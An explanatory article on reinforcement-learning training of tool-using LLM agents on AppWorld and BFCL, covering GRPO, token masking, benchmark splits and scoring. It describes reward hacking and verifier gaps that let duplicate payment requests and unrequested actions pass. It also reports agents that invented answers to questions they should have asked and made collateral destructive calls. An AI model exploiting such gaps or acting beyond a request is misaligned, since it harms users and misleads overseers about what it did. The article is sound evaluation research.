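# Reinforcement-learning training of LLM agents on AppWorld and BFCL: what the scores measure and how training instability shows

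## How a tool-using agent is trained by reinforcement learning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands, such as searching an inbox or sending a payment, and returns the results for the model to read. AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) are simulated software environments for such agents. In AppWorld, the agent writes short pieces of Python to operate imitations of everyday apps. In the multi-turn part of BFCL, it calls functions to handle a series of messages from a user. In both, a program checks whether the agent completed the task.

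Researchers built AppWorld and BFCL as tests. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presented its benchmark as a standard way to evaluate function calling, which the field had lacked. A program that can grade an attempt can also supply a reward, so both environments are now also used for reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) applied RL to AppWorld when existing methods completed less than half of its tasks.

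### One task, from prompt to verdict

An invented example of an AppWorld-style task is "Pay Alice my share of Friday's dinner." The model's input begins with a system prompt, which sets out the rules and the available tools, followed by the user's request. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a search of the user's messages for "Alice". The environment runs the search and appends the result, which shows that dinner cost 60 dollars for the two of them. A *step* is one model output together with the environment's reply. In the next step, the model looks Alice up in the payment app and finds two people with that name, so it uses another step to compare their phone numbers with the user's contacts. Then it sends Alice 30 dollars and marks the task as finished.

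The checking program then runs. AppWorld uses unit tests, small programs that each check one fact about the final state of the apps, such as whether 30 dollars left the account, whether the right Alice received it, or whether nothing else changed. The whole attempt, from the first step to the test results, is a *rollout* (many papers write "trajectory" or "episode"), and the number computed from those results is the *reward*. A sparse reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives partial credit, so an agent that paid the wrong Alice but passed four of six tests would get 0.67. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AppWorld agents trained on the dense reward and then evaluated on the sparse one.

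In RL, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the text so far. The software draws each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same policy can solve the dinner task once and fail it the next time. *Entropy* measures how varied the draws are. It is high when many tokens have a real chance of being drawn and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. RL needs some variety because it learns by comparing different attempts.

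Papers use the word "turn" in two ways. In *CM2*, a method for training tool-using agents, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) divide a dialogue into turns that each open with a user's message and may contain many tool calls. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same division. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) instead use "turn" for a single action and its reply, and complain that the literature applies "multi-turn" to quite different set-ups. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) also use "turn" for a single step in *Explore More, Drift Less*, where the limit of 50 turns per AppWorld task means 50 steps in answer to one request. BFCL labels one category of its tasks "multi-turn", and there the term refers to user messages. A *user turn* is one message from the user plus all the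 steps before the next message. The dinner task has one user turn and four or five steps.

### From scores to an update

The commonest algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

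$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy tries the dinner task four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ arrives at 1.5 and −0.5.) The update then makes the tokens of the successful rollout more probable and those of the three failures less probable.

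If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task uses computing time without contributing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-variance prompts. How often they occur depends on the policy's success rate and the group size. A dense reward can distinguish between rollouts that all fail. For example, four failures that passed five, three, three and one of six tests would get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although none of them paid Alice correctly.

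The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has two more parts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over tasks and sampled groups, and $|o_i|$ for the number of tokens in output $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to token $t$, divided by the probability the policy gave it when the rollout was sampled. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the weights.

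The clip limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in the successful rollout had probability 0.50 when it was sampled. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.60. For a token in a failed rollout that also started at 0.50, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.40. If an earlier update moved a token's probability the wrong way, the correction still applies in full, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms.

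How much the clip matters depends on the set-up. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compared versions of their algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. Those policies were trained from scratch, but in *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on human preferences. They found that the clip was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it did not meaningfully hurt performance. Their models gave one answer per prompt, so the result may not carry over to long rollouts. Where the trainer makes only one update per batch, as Pu and colleagues do, the ratio is always 1 and the clip has no effect.

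The last term is the *KL penalty*, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before RL, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. Values of $\beta$ vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, while Pu and colleagues use 0.0001 in their AppWorld training and still credit the penalty with preventing a late decline.

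Two algorithms closely related to GRPO also appear in work on these benchmarks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, is the source of GRPO's clip. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will go, and computes advantages from those predictions. The leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the *other* rollouts from each reward and skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 therefore give advantages of 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists lower memory use as a benefit of GRPO, since there is no critic to store, but GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt. LOOP, which several AppWorld papers use or compare against, uses RLOO's advantage in PPO's clipped objective.

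After the update, the new policy samples fresh rollouts and the cycle repeats. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 90 AppWorld tasks. Each update used 32 rollouts of each task, or 2,880 in all. The run lasted 90 updates, so over the whole run the policy attempted each task 2,880 times. Trainers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during the run. (Papers often call an update a "step" too, so a "step-90 checkpoint" is the model after 90 updates, not after 90 tool calls.) The *training seed* is the number that starts the random generator behind a run. It affects choices such as the order of the tasks and which tokens the software draws, so the same recipe with another seed yields a different model. Scores can also vary between tests of the same checkpoint, because the agent's outputs at test time are usually random draws too.

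Many recipes put *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) before RL. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example rollouts token by token, without using a reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, write that a single good rollout is enough for SFT, while RL needs several with different scores. SFT can therefore give a weak model its first successes, without which RL has nothing to reinforce when the reward is sparse. SFT also requires a person or a stronger model to produce the examples, and Pu and colleagues trained without it.

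### Why many steps are harder than one answer

GRPO was developed on mathematics problems, where the model reads a question, writes one response and gets a score. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the limiting case of a decision process, with only one decision. A tool-using agent makes many decisions, and each one changes what it will face next. It sees only the part of the environment that its calls return, so it can't know, for example, that there are two people named Alice until it looks them up.

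Agent rollouts are long. Outputs in *DeepSeekMath* ran to at most 1,024 tokens, while an AppWorld rollout in the training run of Pu and colleagues could take 50 steps and about 32,000 tokens. At 2,880 rollouts per update, that sets a ceiling of roughly 90 million tokens. Lowering the *interaction budget*, the number of steps and tokens that the agent may use on one task, saves money, but an agent that runs out of budget before it can finish never earns a reward to learn from. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested different budgets on SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks. With 10 tool calls and 3,000 tokens of context, RL left the model's score at 3%. With 40 calls and 6,000 tokens, the score rose from 4% to 22%.

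Each rollout is also scored only once, at the end, and plain GRPO gives every token the model wrote in it the same advantage. Suppose one of the three failed attempts at the dinner task found the right amount and the right Alice, and then sent the money twice. Its correct searches get the same −0.58 as the duplicate payment. Over many rollouts this should partly average out, because the same searches also appear in successful attempts, but with few rollouts per task, training can substantially discourage the good steps of a failed attempt. The evidence is mixed on whether scoring each step separately helps. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that step-level rewards sped up training, but that stability depended heavily on the algorithm. In the CM2 experiments, Zhang and colleagues got steadier training from coarsely assigned rewards, which they attribute to noise in their simulated tools and in the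 language model that judged the attempts.

The third difficulty does not arise in one-answer problems. By the end of a rollout, the context alternates between text the model wrote and text the environment returned, such as search results, error messages and account records. The objective above covers all the tokens in an output, so if applied unchanged, it would also raise the probability of the environment's replies in successful rollouts and lower it in failed ones. This would train the model to write search results itself, when its job is to request and read them.

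The remedy is a mask that sets $M_{i,t}=1$ for tokens the policy produced and $M_{i,t}=0$ for tokens from the environment. The training code multiplies each term of the objective by the mask and averages over the policy's tokens only. Pu and colleagues apply the mask to both the clipped term and the KL penalty, and Wang and Ammanabrolu likewise compute the loss only on the agent's own actions. The model still reads the masked text, and its later tokens depend on it. For example, if the environment replies "two results for Alice", the update can reinforce the decision to check the phone number without training the model to produce that reply.

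Chat models use *control tokens*, special symbols that mark structure, such as the start of a tool call or the end of a message. The control tokens that the model emits are actions, so the mask includes them in training along with ordinary words. An update can therefore damage the model's use of control tokens as easily as its choice of words.

### Training and testing in the same world

Barber and Denain list three uses for an environment: RL, benchmarking, and producing example rollouts for SFT. When one environment is used for both training and testing, the test tasks may be new to the agent, but it has usually encountered the tool descriptions, reply format and style of checks in training. A general-purpose model on the same leaderboard may have had no practice in the environment and be relying on the tool documentation in its prompt. Comparing the two shows how well a small model can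 do with practice in this environment, but is much weaker evidence of which would cope better with unfamiliar software.

Training an agent outside the benchmark gives a cleaner test of whether its skills generalize. Zhang and colleagues trained their CM2 agent in an environment where a language model simulates more than 5,000 tools. On BFCL, it scored 10 points higher than the same model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. They also criticize an earlier method for training on data from the same domain as its evaluation. AppWorld partly guards against this because the harder of its two test sets includes apps that are missing from the training tasks.

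Using the same checker for training and scoring also risks hiding reward hacking, meaning a high score obtained without doing the task, which Barber and Denain's interviewees named as a top concern. For example, if AppWorld's tests for the dinner task did not detect a second payment, RL would not discourage double payments. If the test tasks had the same gap, the final score would count double payments as successes. An independent test could expose the problem, provided it did not share that gap.

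The choice of checkpoint can also inflate a score. If a team tests twenty checkpoints and reports the best, it has used the test set to choose a model, and some of that checkpoint's lead over the others will be luck. AppWorld provides separate development tasks for making this choice. Pu and colleagues avoided it by always evaluating the checkpoint from update 90.

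## AppWorld: its tasks, its tests and its scores

AppWorld, published by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues in 2024, imitates nine everyday apps: Amazon, Spotify, Gmail, Venmo (payments), Splitwise (shared expenses), Todoist (to-do lists), SimpleNote, a phone and a file system. About 100 fictitious people use the apps, and their data fills 101 database tables with some 370,000 rows, according to *ProST* (2025), which used AppWorld to train teams of small agents. Many of these people are relatives, roommates or coworkers. When a request mentions "my roommates", the agent can find out who they are by searching the phone's contacts.

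An agent operates the apps by writing Python code that can call 457 functions. The environment returns whatever the code prints, or an error message. Variables persist between steps, so the agent can log in to an app once and reuse the access token. Of the two helper apps, ApiDocs holds the functions' documentation, and Supervisor supplies the user's passwords and receives the agent's signal that it has finished. *Position* (2026), which also reports experiments in AppWorld, gives averages of 1.8 apps and 9.5 functions per task, with a maximum of 26 functions.

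The documentation matters because the functions have 1,470 parameters in total, and guesses tend to fail. In one rollout printed in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, the agent tried to get a password by calling `show_account_credentials`, which does not exist. After the error message, it tried `show_account_passwords`, which worked.

Tasks come from templates called *scenarios*, each with blanks to fill, such as an order for a shirt in some colour and size. The benchmark has 250 scenarios with three tasks each. According to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each scenario has a program whose setup code picks a user, fills in the blanks and adjusts the database to match. The program also contains evaluation code, which defines the unit tests, and a reference solution, which proves that an agent could pass the tests.

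### One task and its four tests

In one real AppWorld task, much like the invented dinner example, the user asks the agent to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who have not yet paid their share of a work dinner. The agent has to work out who still owes money and how much. The reference solution sends three requests.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes the four tests for this task. They check that

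- the agent's final answer is as expected;
- only the expected database tables changed;
- nobody edited or deleted the payment requests that already existed;
- the new requests match the expected shares, coworker by coworker.

The checks on tables and on old requests guard against side effects. An agent that billed the right people but also deleted an old request would fail the task.

None of the tests checks how the agent completed the task, so different solutions can pass. In the paper on LOOP, the algorithm introduced in the previous section, one trained agent made 100 attempts at a task about liking roommates' payments. It succeeded 98 times, with 94 different sequences of function calls. A checker that compared the agent's calls with a single reference solution would have failed nearly all of these successful attempts.

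The dinner tests miss an error very similar to the double payment imagined earlier. An agent that bills a coworker twice still passes all four tests, because no test counts the new requests. The last check builds a lookup table with one entry per coworker, so a second identical request to the same person doesn't change the table.

Abrich looked for such gaps in 48 tasks from 16 scenarios by making small edits to the reference solutions. The tests rejected all 168 edits that left work undone or changed a value. They also rejected all 43 runs that solved a task differing from the one under test in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient. Other edits repeated the last action. In 11 scenarios, the repeat added nothing that AppWorld's write counters registered (one of these repeats was liking a song that the user already liked). In the other five, it did add something. The tests caught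 three of these repeats, including a duplicate Venmo *payment*, but missed the ones in the dinner scenario and in a scenario about adding songs to a queue.

Adding one line per scenario to count the new records closed both gaps without failing any correct solution. But the count doesn't catch every unrequested action. In one run on the song-queue scenario, the agent also started playing music without being asked, and it passed both the original and the repaired tests.

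It's unclear whether any of this has affected published scores. Abrich audited only training and development tasks, and trained no model. In the runs that AppWorld's creators released in 2024, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request sent the same one twice, unprompted. But all 29 failed, nine of them on a test that requires exactly one new request, so at least some of the test tasks do check the number of requests. The dinner scenario matters more for training, since it is among the 90 tasks that Pu and colleagues used, and their reward is the same whether the agent bills twice or correctly.

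AppWorld's tests are very good at detecting missing or wrong work but less reliable at detecting unnecessary work. A high score is therefore solid evidence that the agent did what users asked, but weaker evidence that it did nothing else.

### The splits, and why the totals differ

AppWorld divides its scenarios into four sets and keeps the three tasks of each scenario in the same set, so an agent is never tested on a different version of a task it trained on.

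| Set | Tasks in the original paper | Tasks available | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train | 105 | 90 | training |
| Dev | 60 | 57 | choosing checkpoints and settings |
| Test-normal | 168 | 168 | testing on familiar apps |
| Test-challenge | 417 | 417 | testing with some unseen apps |
| Total | 750 | 732 | |

Papers disagree mostly on the first two rows. The original paper reported 105 training and 60 development tasks, and later papers often repeat those figures, but the public release contains 90 and 57. Some teams also use only part of the release. LOOP trained on 72 tasks, leaving out the hardest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) used 55 development tasks, excluding two whose definitions had bugs.

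Some training tasks may be faulty as well. The LOOP team let the untrained Qwen2.5-32B attempt each of the 90 training tasks repeatedly, for up to eight hours per task, and it solved 87. The other three all belong to one scenario, and the team suspects that its instructions are incomplete.

Papers do agree on the two test sets. Test-challenge has unseen apps, but its tasks also need more complex sequences of actions, so a lower score there does not by itself show that an agent has overfitted to the training apps.

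### TGC and SGC

*Task goal completion* (TGC) is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every test. In one of LOOP's rollouts, the user asked the agent to download the songs in their Spotify library that they had liked. The agent downloaded all the songs the user had liked, including some outside the library. It passed four of six tests, so the attempt counts as zero towards TGC.

*Scenario goal completion* (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent completes all three tasks. It is meant to measure consistency. An agent that can order the blue shirt but not the red one gets no credit for that scenario.

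If every task had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, SGC would be $p^3$. LOOP's best agent had a test-normal TGC of 71.3%, which would give an SGC of $0.713^3$, or 36%, but its actual SGC was 53.6%. Chen and colleagues report a TGC of 85.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of original AppWorld tasks, which would give an SGC of 62%, but they report 70.6%. Tasks from the same scenario evidently tend to succeed or fail together.

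We would expect this if some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half of the scenarios and has an independent 50% chance on each of the three tasks in every other scenario. Its TGC is 75%, and the cube of that is 42%. But its SGC is 56%, because it completes all of the easy scenarios and one in eight of the hard ones.

The GPT-5.5 figures match 87 of 102 tasks and 24 of 34 scenarios, so the 15 failed tasks were spread over ten scenarios. SGC would have been 56% if each failure had been in a different scenario, and 85% if the agent had failed all three tasks in five scenarios. SGC therefore adds information about how failures are distributed, but it is coarser than TGC. On test-normal, one scenario changes SGC by 1.8 points, while one task changes TGC by 0.6. Because failures cluster within scenarios, 168 tasks also give a less precise estimate of an agent's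 performance than 168 unrelated tasks would.

A 2026 paper on ASSAY, a system that chooses which written skills an agent sees for each task, expands SGC as "sub-goal completion" rather than "scenario goal completion". The share of sub-goals completed would be a different and much more lenient measure. Scenario goal completion can never exceed TGC on the same set, because each completed scenario contributes three completed tasks. A reported SGC above the TGC for the same set is therefore a different measure.

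### LOOP and the start of training in AppWorld

AppWorld became a training environment in early 2025, when a team at Apple used it to train the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The team knew of no earlier report of using RL to train an agent that works across several apps through direct function calls.

In each round, LOOP draws 40 tasks and samples six rollouts per task. Each rollout's reward is the fraction of unit tests it passes. LOOP then updates the model several times on the same batch, applying PPO's clipping to each token separately. The best run took 42 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, with half generating rollouts and half updating the model.

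The training pool had only 24 scenarios of three tasks each. The team had tried including the hardest training tasks and found that they hurt performance. Pu and colleagues dispute the team's explanation and kept those tasks in their own training. Despite the small training pool, the model's TGC rose from 39.2% to 71.3% on test-normal and from 21.0% to 45.7% on test-challenge. OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model with no training in AppWorld, scored 61.9% and 36.7%.

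LOOP training raised the model's score by 32 points on test-normal and 25 on test-challenge, so most of the improvement carried over to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps. The trained agent scored 26 points lower on test-challenge than on test-normal, about the same drop as o1's 25 points. If LOOP had mainly taught the model the particular apps in the training tasks, its agent's score should have dropped much more than o1's.

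Imitation did far worse. When the team fine-tuned the model on AppWorld's reference solutions, its test-normal TGC fell to 6.2%. The people who wrote those solutions already knew what was in the database. For example, one training task requires the agent to read a text message and reply with the right list of films, but a fixed program can already contain the list. The fine-tuned model memorized solutions to the training tasks and stopped looking things up. Training the model to imitate its own successful rollouts avoided this problem and reached 47.9%.

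Among the RL algorithms, GRPO reached 58.0% on test-normal and PPO with a learned critic reached 50.8%. LOOP's score fell from 71.3% to 61.9% when GRPO's division by the standard deviation was added. Each of these figures is for the best checkpoint of the algorithm's best training run, so the comparisons need some caution. Averaged over three training runs, LOOP scored 66.4%, still the highest of the RL methods.

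Many teams followed, and Pu and colleagues sort their training methods into four families. The first, which includes LOOP and Pu and colleagues' own CANOPY, uses only the final test results as the training signal. The second adds finer credit for individual steps, and the third has the agent build a library of reusable skills. The fourth is mixed and includes methods that fine-tune on a stronger model's rollouts or create new training tasks.

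### Where scores stood in 2026

CANOPY took first place on AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026 with Qwen3-14B, a model less than half the size of LOOP's.

| Agent | Trained by RL in AppWorld | Test-normal TGC | Test-challenge TGC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | no | 48.8 | 30.2 |
| o1 | no | 61.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with LOOP | yes | 71.3 | 45.7 |
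| Qwen3-14B with CANOPY | yes | 86.9 | 67.6 |

Other work does not change the model's weights but builds software, usually called a scaffold or harness, around the model. Pu and colleagues list systems that divide a task among several agents, keep written playbooks of what has worked, or compress the context as it grows. Most of these systems depend on a strong underlying model.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, a dataset of task-by-task results from leaderboard submissions, lists one score for each underlying model: 73.2% for Qwen3-14B, 62.1% for GPT-4.1, 54.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and 47.4% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It doesn't list the training or the scaffold, so Qwen3-14B's large lead over GPT-4.1 doesn't show that the small open model is better on its own. The Qwen3-14B entry is almost certainly the trained CANOPY agent, whose two test scores, pooled over all 585 test tasks, also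 come to 73.2%. The Qwen2.5-32B entry must also be a trained agent, since the untrained model's scores pool to only 26%.

More recent frontier models score well with much less help. GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% using a simple loop in which the model reasons, writes code and reads the result. Its test had the same number of tasks and scenarios as the 34-scenario subset of test-challenge on which Chen and colleagues built their new benchmark. If these are the same tasks, GPT-5.5's score should be compared with CANOPY's 67.6% on test-challenge, not its 86.9% on test-normal, and GPT-5.5 would be well ahead on tasks with unfamiliar apps. This comparison is rough because the 34 scenarios are only a quarter of test-challenge and might be easier than the rest. Still, CANOPY's lead over the systems of early 2026 is weak evidence that a trained 14-billion-weight model matches current frontier models on apps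 it wasn't trained on.

Leaderboard entries also differ in protocol. In the standard set-up, the agent starts each task afresh. HCL-GP, which breaks tasks into reusable pieces of program, uses what Pu and colleagues call a "non-standard joint-scenario protocol" and debugs its programs at test time. A scenario's tasks share a template, so a program that works for one may need only a new name or amount for the next. Handling the tasks jointly could therefore be a large advantage, and would probably help SGC most. HCL-GP's scores should not be ranked with those of agents that handle one task at a time.

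Other differences are less visible. Most of the scores that Pu and colleagues collected come from one attempt per task, but some are averages over three, four or eight attempts. CANOPY's agent had a larger interaction budget at test time than in training. Pu and colleagues warn that their chart shows where families of methods fall and does not rank systems on one axis.

### AppWorld-UL: tasks that require a question

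In the original AppWorld benchmark, the instructions and the database contain everything the agent needs. The LOOP team noted that AppWorld lacked, among other things, ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and requests for confirmation. Chen and colleagues added these in AppWorld-UL ("user in the loop"), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Chen and colleagues took 34 scenarios from test-challenge and rewrote each in three ways. In one version, the request is ambiguous, such as when the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought several. In a second version, the request is impossible as stated, for instance because an email address does not exist. In the third, the agent must get the user's approval before acting, for instance because a price has gone up. This gave 306 tasks, and combinations of the three changes added 210, for 516 in all.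 Each rewrite took about six hours by hand.

The agent can send the user a message through the Supervisor app, and a language model writes the reply. To keep the model from revealing too much or making things up, each task comes with a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches one on the list, the model gives the listed answer. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. Chen and colleagues read 312 replies and judged four to be wrong. The scores, I-TGC and I-SGC, work like the originals but add a test that checks whether the agent asked everything on the list.

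The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, reached an I-TGC of 48.6% and an I-SGC of 30.2%. GPT-5.5 reached an I-TGC of 41.8%, and the best open model, GLM 5.1, reached 38.9%. When Claude Opus 4.7 was limited to ordinary function calls instead of writing code, its I-TGC was only 27.3%. Some sources give a smaller size for the benchmark because an earlier abstract of *AppWorld-UL* describes only the first 306 tasks, with GPT-5 in the lead at 38.2%.

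To find out how much of the difficulty came from the conversation, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all the user's answers in advance. The model completed 78.1% of the tasks with those answers, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer anything. So most of the failures came from not getting the missing information, and relatively few from being unable to use the apps. Some agents never noticed that anything was missing, while others noticed and invented an answer.

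All the agents in the comparison use general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how an agent trained by RL on AppWorld would do. Such an agent might do poorly, because every original task can be solved without the user's help, and so it would never have earned a reward in training by asking a question.

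## BFCL multi-turn: its checks and the training splits made from it

BFCL began as a test of single calls. In its single-turn categories, the model reads one request and a list of function descriptions, then replies with the calls it would make. The checker parses each call into a function name and arguments and compares these with a reference answer. This works well when a request has one correct call, but many sequences of calls can complete a longer task, and this comparison would mark most of them wrong. Version 3 added multi-turn tasks, in which the agent's calls run in simulated services and the checker examines what they did. Version 4 kept these tasks and added others, including web search and memory tasks. Some papers report "V3" multi-turn scores and others "V4", but both versions have the same four multi-turn categories of 200 tasks each.

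### Eight services and 200 conversations

In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the multi-turn checker's code and counted what the tasks contain. The tasks use eight simulated services with 128 functions in total. Four of the services (a file system, a trading account, travel booking and vehicle control) appear in 50 conversations each. The other four (messaging, a social network, support tickets and a calculator) appear in 25 to 40 each, usually in a supporting role. In one task, the user asks the agent to fill a car's tank, lock the doors and start the engine, and then to post a tweet about the road trip.

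The user is a script that sends a fixed list of messages, one each time the agent stops calling functions, regardless of what the agent has written. On average, a conversation in the base category has 3.7 user turns, and its reference solution makes 5.7 calls.

The four categories are versions of the same 200 conversations:

- *Base* gives the agent all the functions and information it needs.
- *Missing function* withholds a function that the agent needs and supplies it later.
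- *Missing parameter* leaves a necessary detail out of a request, and the user's next message provides it.
- *Long context* gives the agent much more information to keep track of.

The two "missing" categories add one user turn to each conversation, in which the agent should make no call and instead report the problem or ask for the missing detail. The 800 tasks are therefore much less varied than their number suggests, which matters a great deal when a team splits them into training and test tasks.

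### How the checker reaches a verdict

BFCL sets up two copies of each service in the same initial state, then runs the agent's calls in one and the reference calls in the other. It makes two comparisons for each user turn. The *state check* passes if all the public data in the agent's copy match the reference copy. The *response check* passes if every result that the reference calls returned in this user turn is among the results the agent has received so far, in any order. If the reference includes a call for a user turn and the agent makes none, the user turn fails immediately. One failed user turn fails the whole task, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each of four user turns would complete 66% of such tasks.

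*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents on BFCL, includes a missing-parameter task that shows how both checks work. The user first asks for the price of an economy flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The reference solution looks up the airport nearest to each city, gets the codes RMS and SBK, and requests the price, which is 220. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B guessed the codes RVM and STB instead. The travel service replied that no route was available, and the model told the user that there was no direct flight. The state check passed because nothing in the travel service had changed. The response check failed because the agent had never received the two codes or the price, so the task had already failed at this point.

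Next, the user asks for a daily spending limit without naming an amount. The reference contains no call for this user turn and the model made none, so the turn counted as correct. The model had asked for authentication details instead of the missing amount, but the checker doesn't evaluate the agent's messages to the user.

In the last part of the task, the user gives the amount as 15,400 pounds. The reference converts this to 22,000 dollars before setting the limit. The untrained model set the limit to 15,400, so the state check failed.

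After training, the model made the same wrong guess about the airport codes, but then looked up both airports and requested the price again. It also converted the currency and passed the task, with no penalty for the failed first call.

The response check can also fail an agent that gives the user the right answer. If an agent guessed RMS and SBK and asked for the price directly, the results of the two lookups would be missing. Hu and colleagues found similar cases when they audited failed user turns. For example, an agent that skips adding a stock to a watchlist can leave the right state if the addition would have changed nothing, but it lacks the response that the checker expects. The check is more useful when an agent books a flight and then cancels it, because this leaves the same empty record as never booking and only the responses differ.

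BFCL is therefore stricter than AppWorld about how an agent completes a task. It accepts unnecessary calls but can fail an agent for taking a shortcut. This gives an agent trained on the pass-or-fail result a reason to make extra lookups, because leaving out a lookup might fail the task, while an extra one can do so only by using up the step limit.

Other features of the checker make it more lenient. BFCL has disabled the check on the order of calls. The state check skips private data, including the file system's current directory, so an agent can move to the wrong folder without penalty until a later call exposes the mistake. The checker also silently drops any output it can't decode as a call.

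A function call in a user turn that needs none often doesn't lower the score, but Hu and colleagues label every such call as an error. In the last 12 updates of one training run, 54% of rollouts passed, while 64% contained at least one user turn with an error label. So at least 18% of rollouts passed despite a labelled error, and unneeded calls are the most likely explanation.

### Extra calls and unanswered questions

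Kovalenko and Redchych built CAREFUL-Bench to measure what this checker leaves out. They ran every function in BFCL's simulators, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 of the 128 functions can change the state. Four annotators, two people and two Claude models, then judged which of these are *destructive*, meaning that the effect reaches someone else or can't be undone. A function was included if even one annotator called it destructive, which gave a final list of 24. The list covers deleting files, sending messages, posting tweets and moving money, but also filing a support ticket and pressing a car's brake pedal.

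By this definition, the reference solutions act destructively in 322 of the 734 user turns in the base category, or 44%, and never ask for confirmation first. These actions may not be reckless, since a clear request to post a tweet is arguably permission enough and BFCL's users state every value in their requests. But an agent that stops to confirm will fail, because the scripted user can't answer its question. The next message arrives, and the checker records a user turn without the required call. No user turn in any category rewards an agent for asking permission, although the two "missing" categories reward it for asking for information.

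In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned models to confirm before making destructive calls, which lowered one model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by about 1.5 points. The fine-tuned models also made two to four times as many extra calls that changed data, which the score did not reflect.

CAREFUL-Bench replays the logs of ordinary BFCL runs without rerunning the model or using a language model as a judge. It counts *collateral* calls, which are destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and *duplicate writes*, which repeat a call that makes a further change each time it runs. A task passes the stricter "effect-safe" score only if its run passes BFCL's checker and contains neither.

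Kovalenko and Redchych scored 11 open models and two Claude models in this way. The ranking of the open models barely changed, but the leader fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a model specialized in function calling, dropped from an official score of 70.1% to 53.6%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped only from 64.9% to 59.1%. Many of the collateral calls came in the missing-function category, where models substituted a destructive function for the absent one. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 collateral calls there, compared with 48 in the base category.

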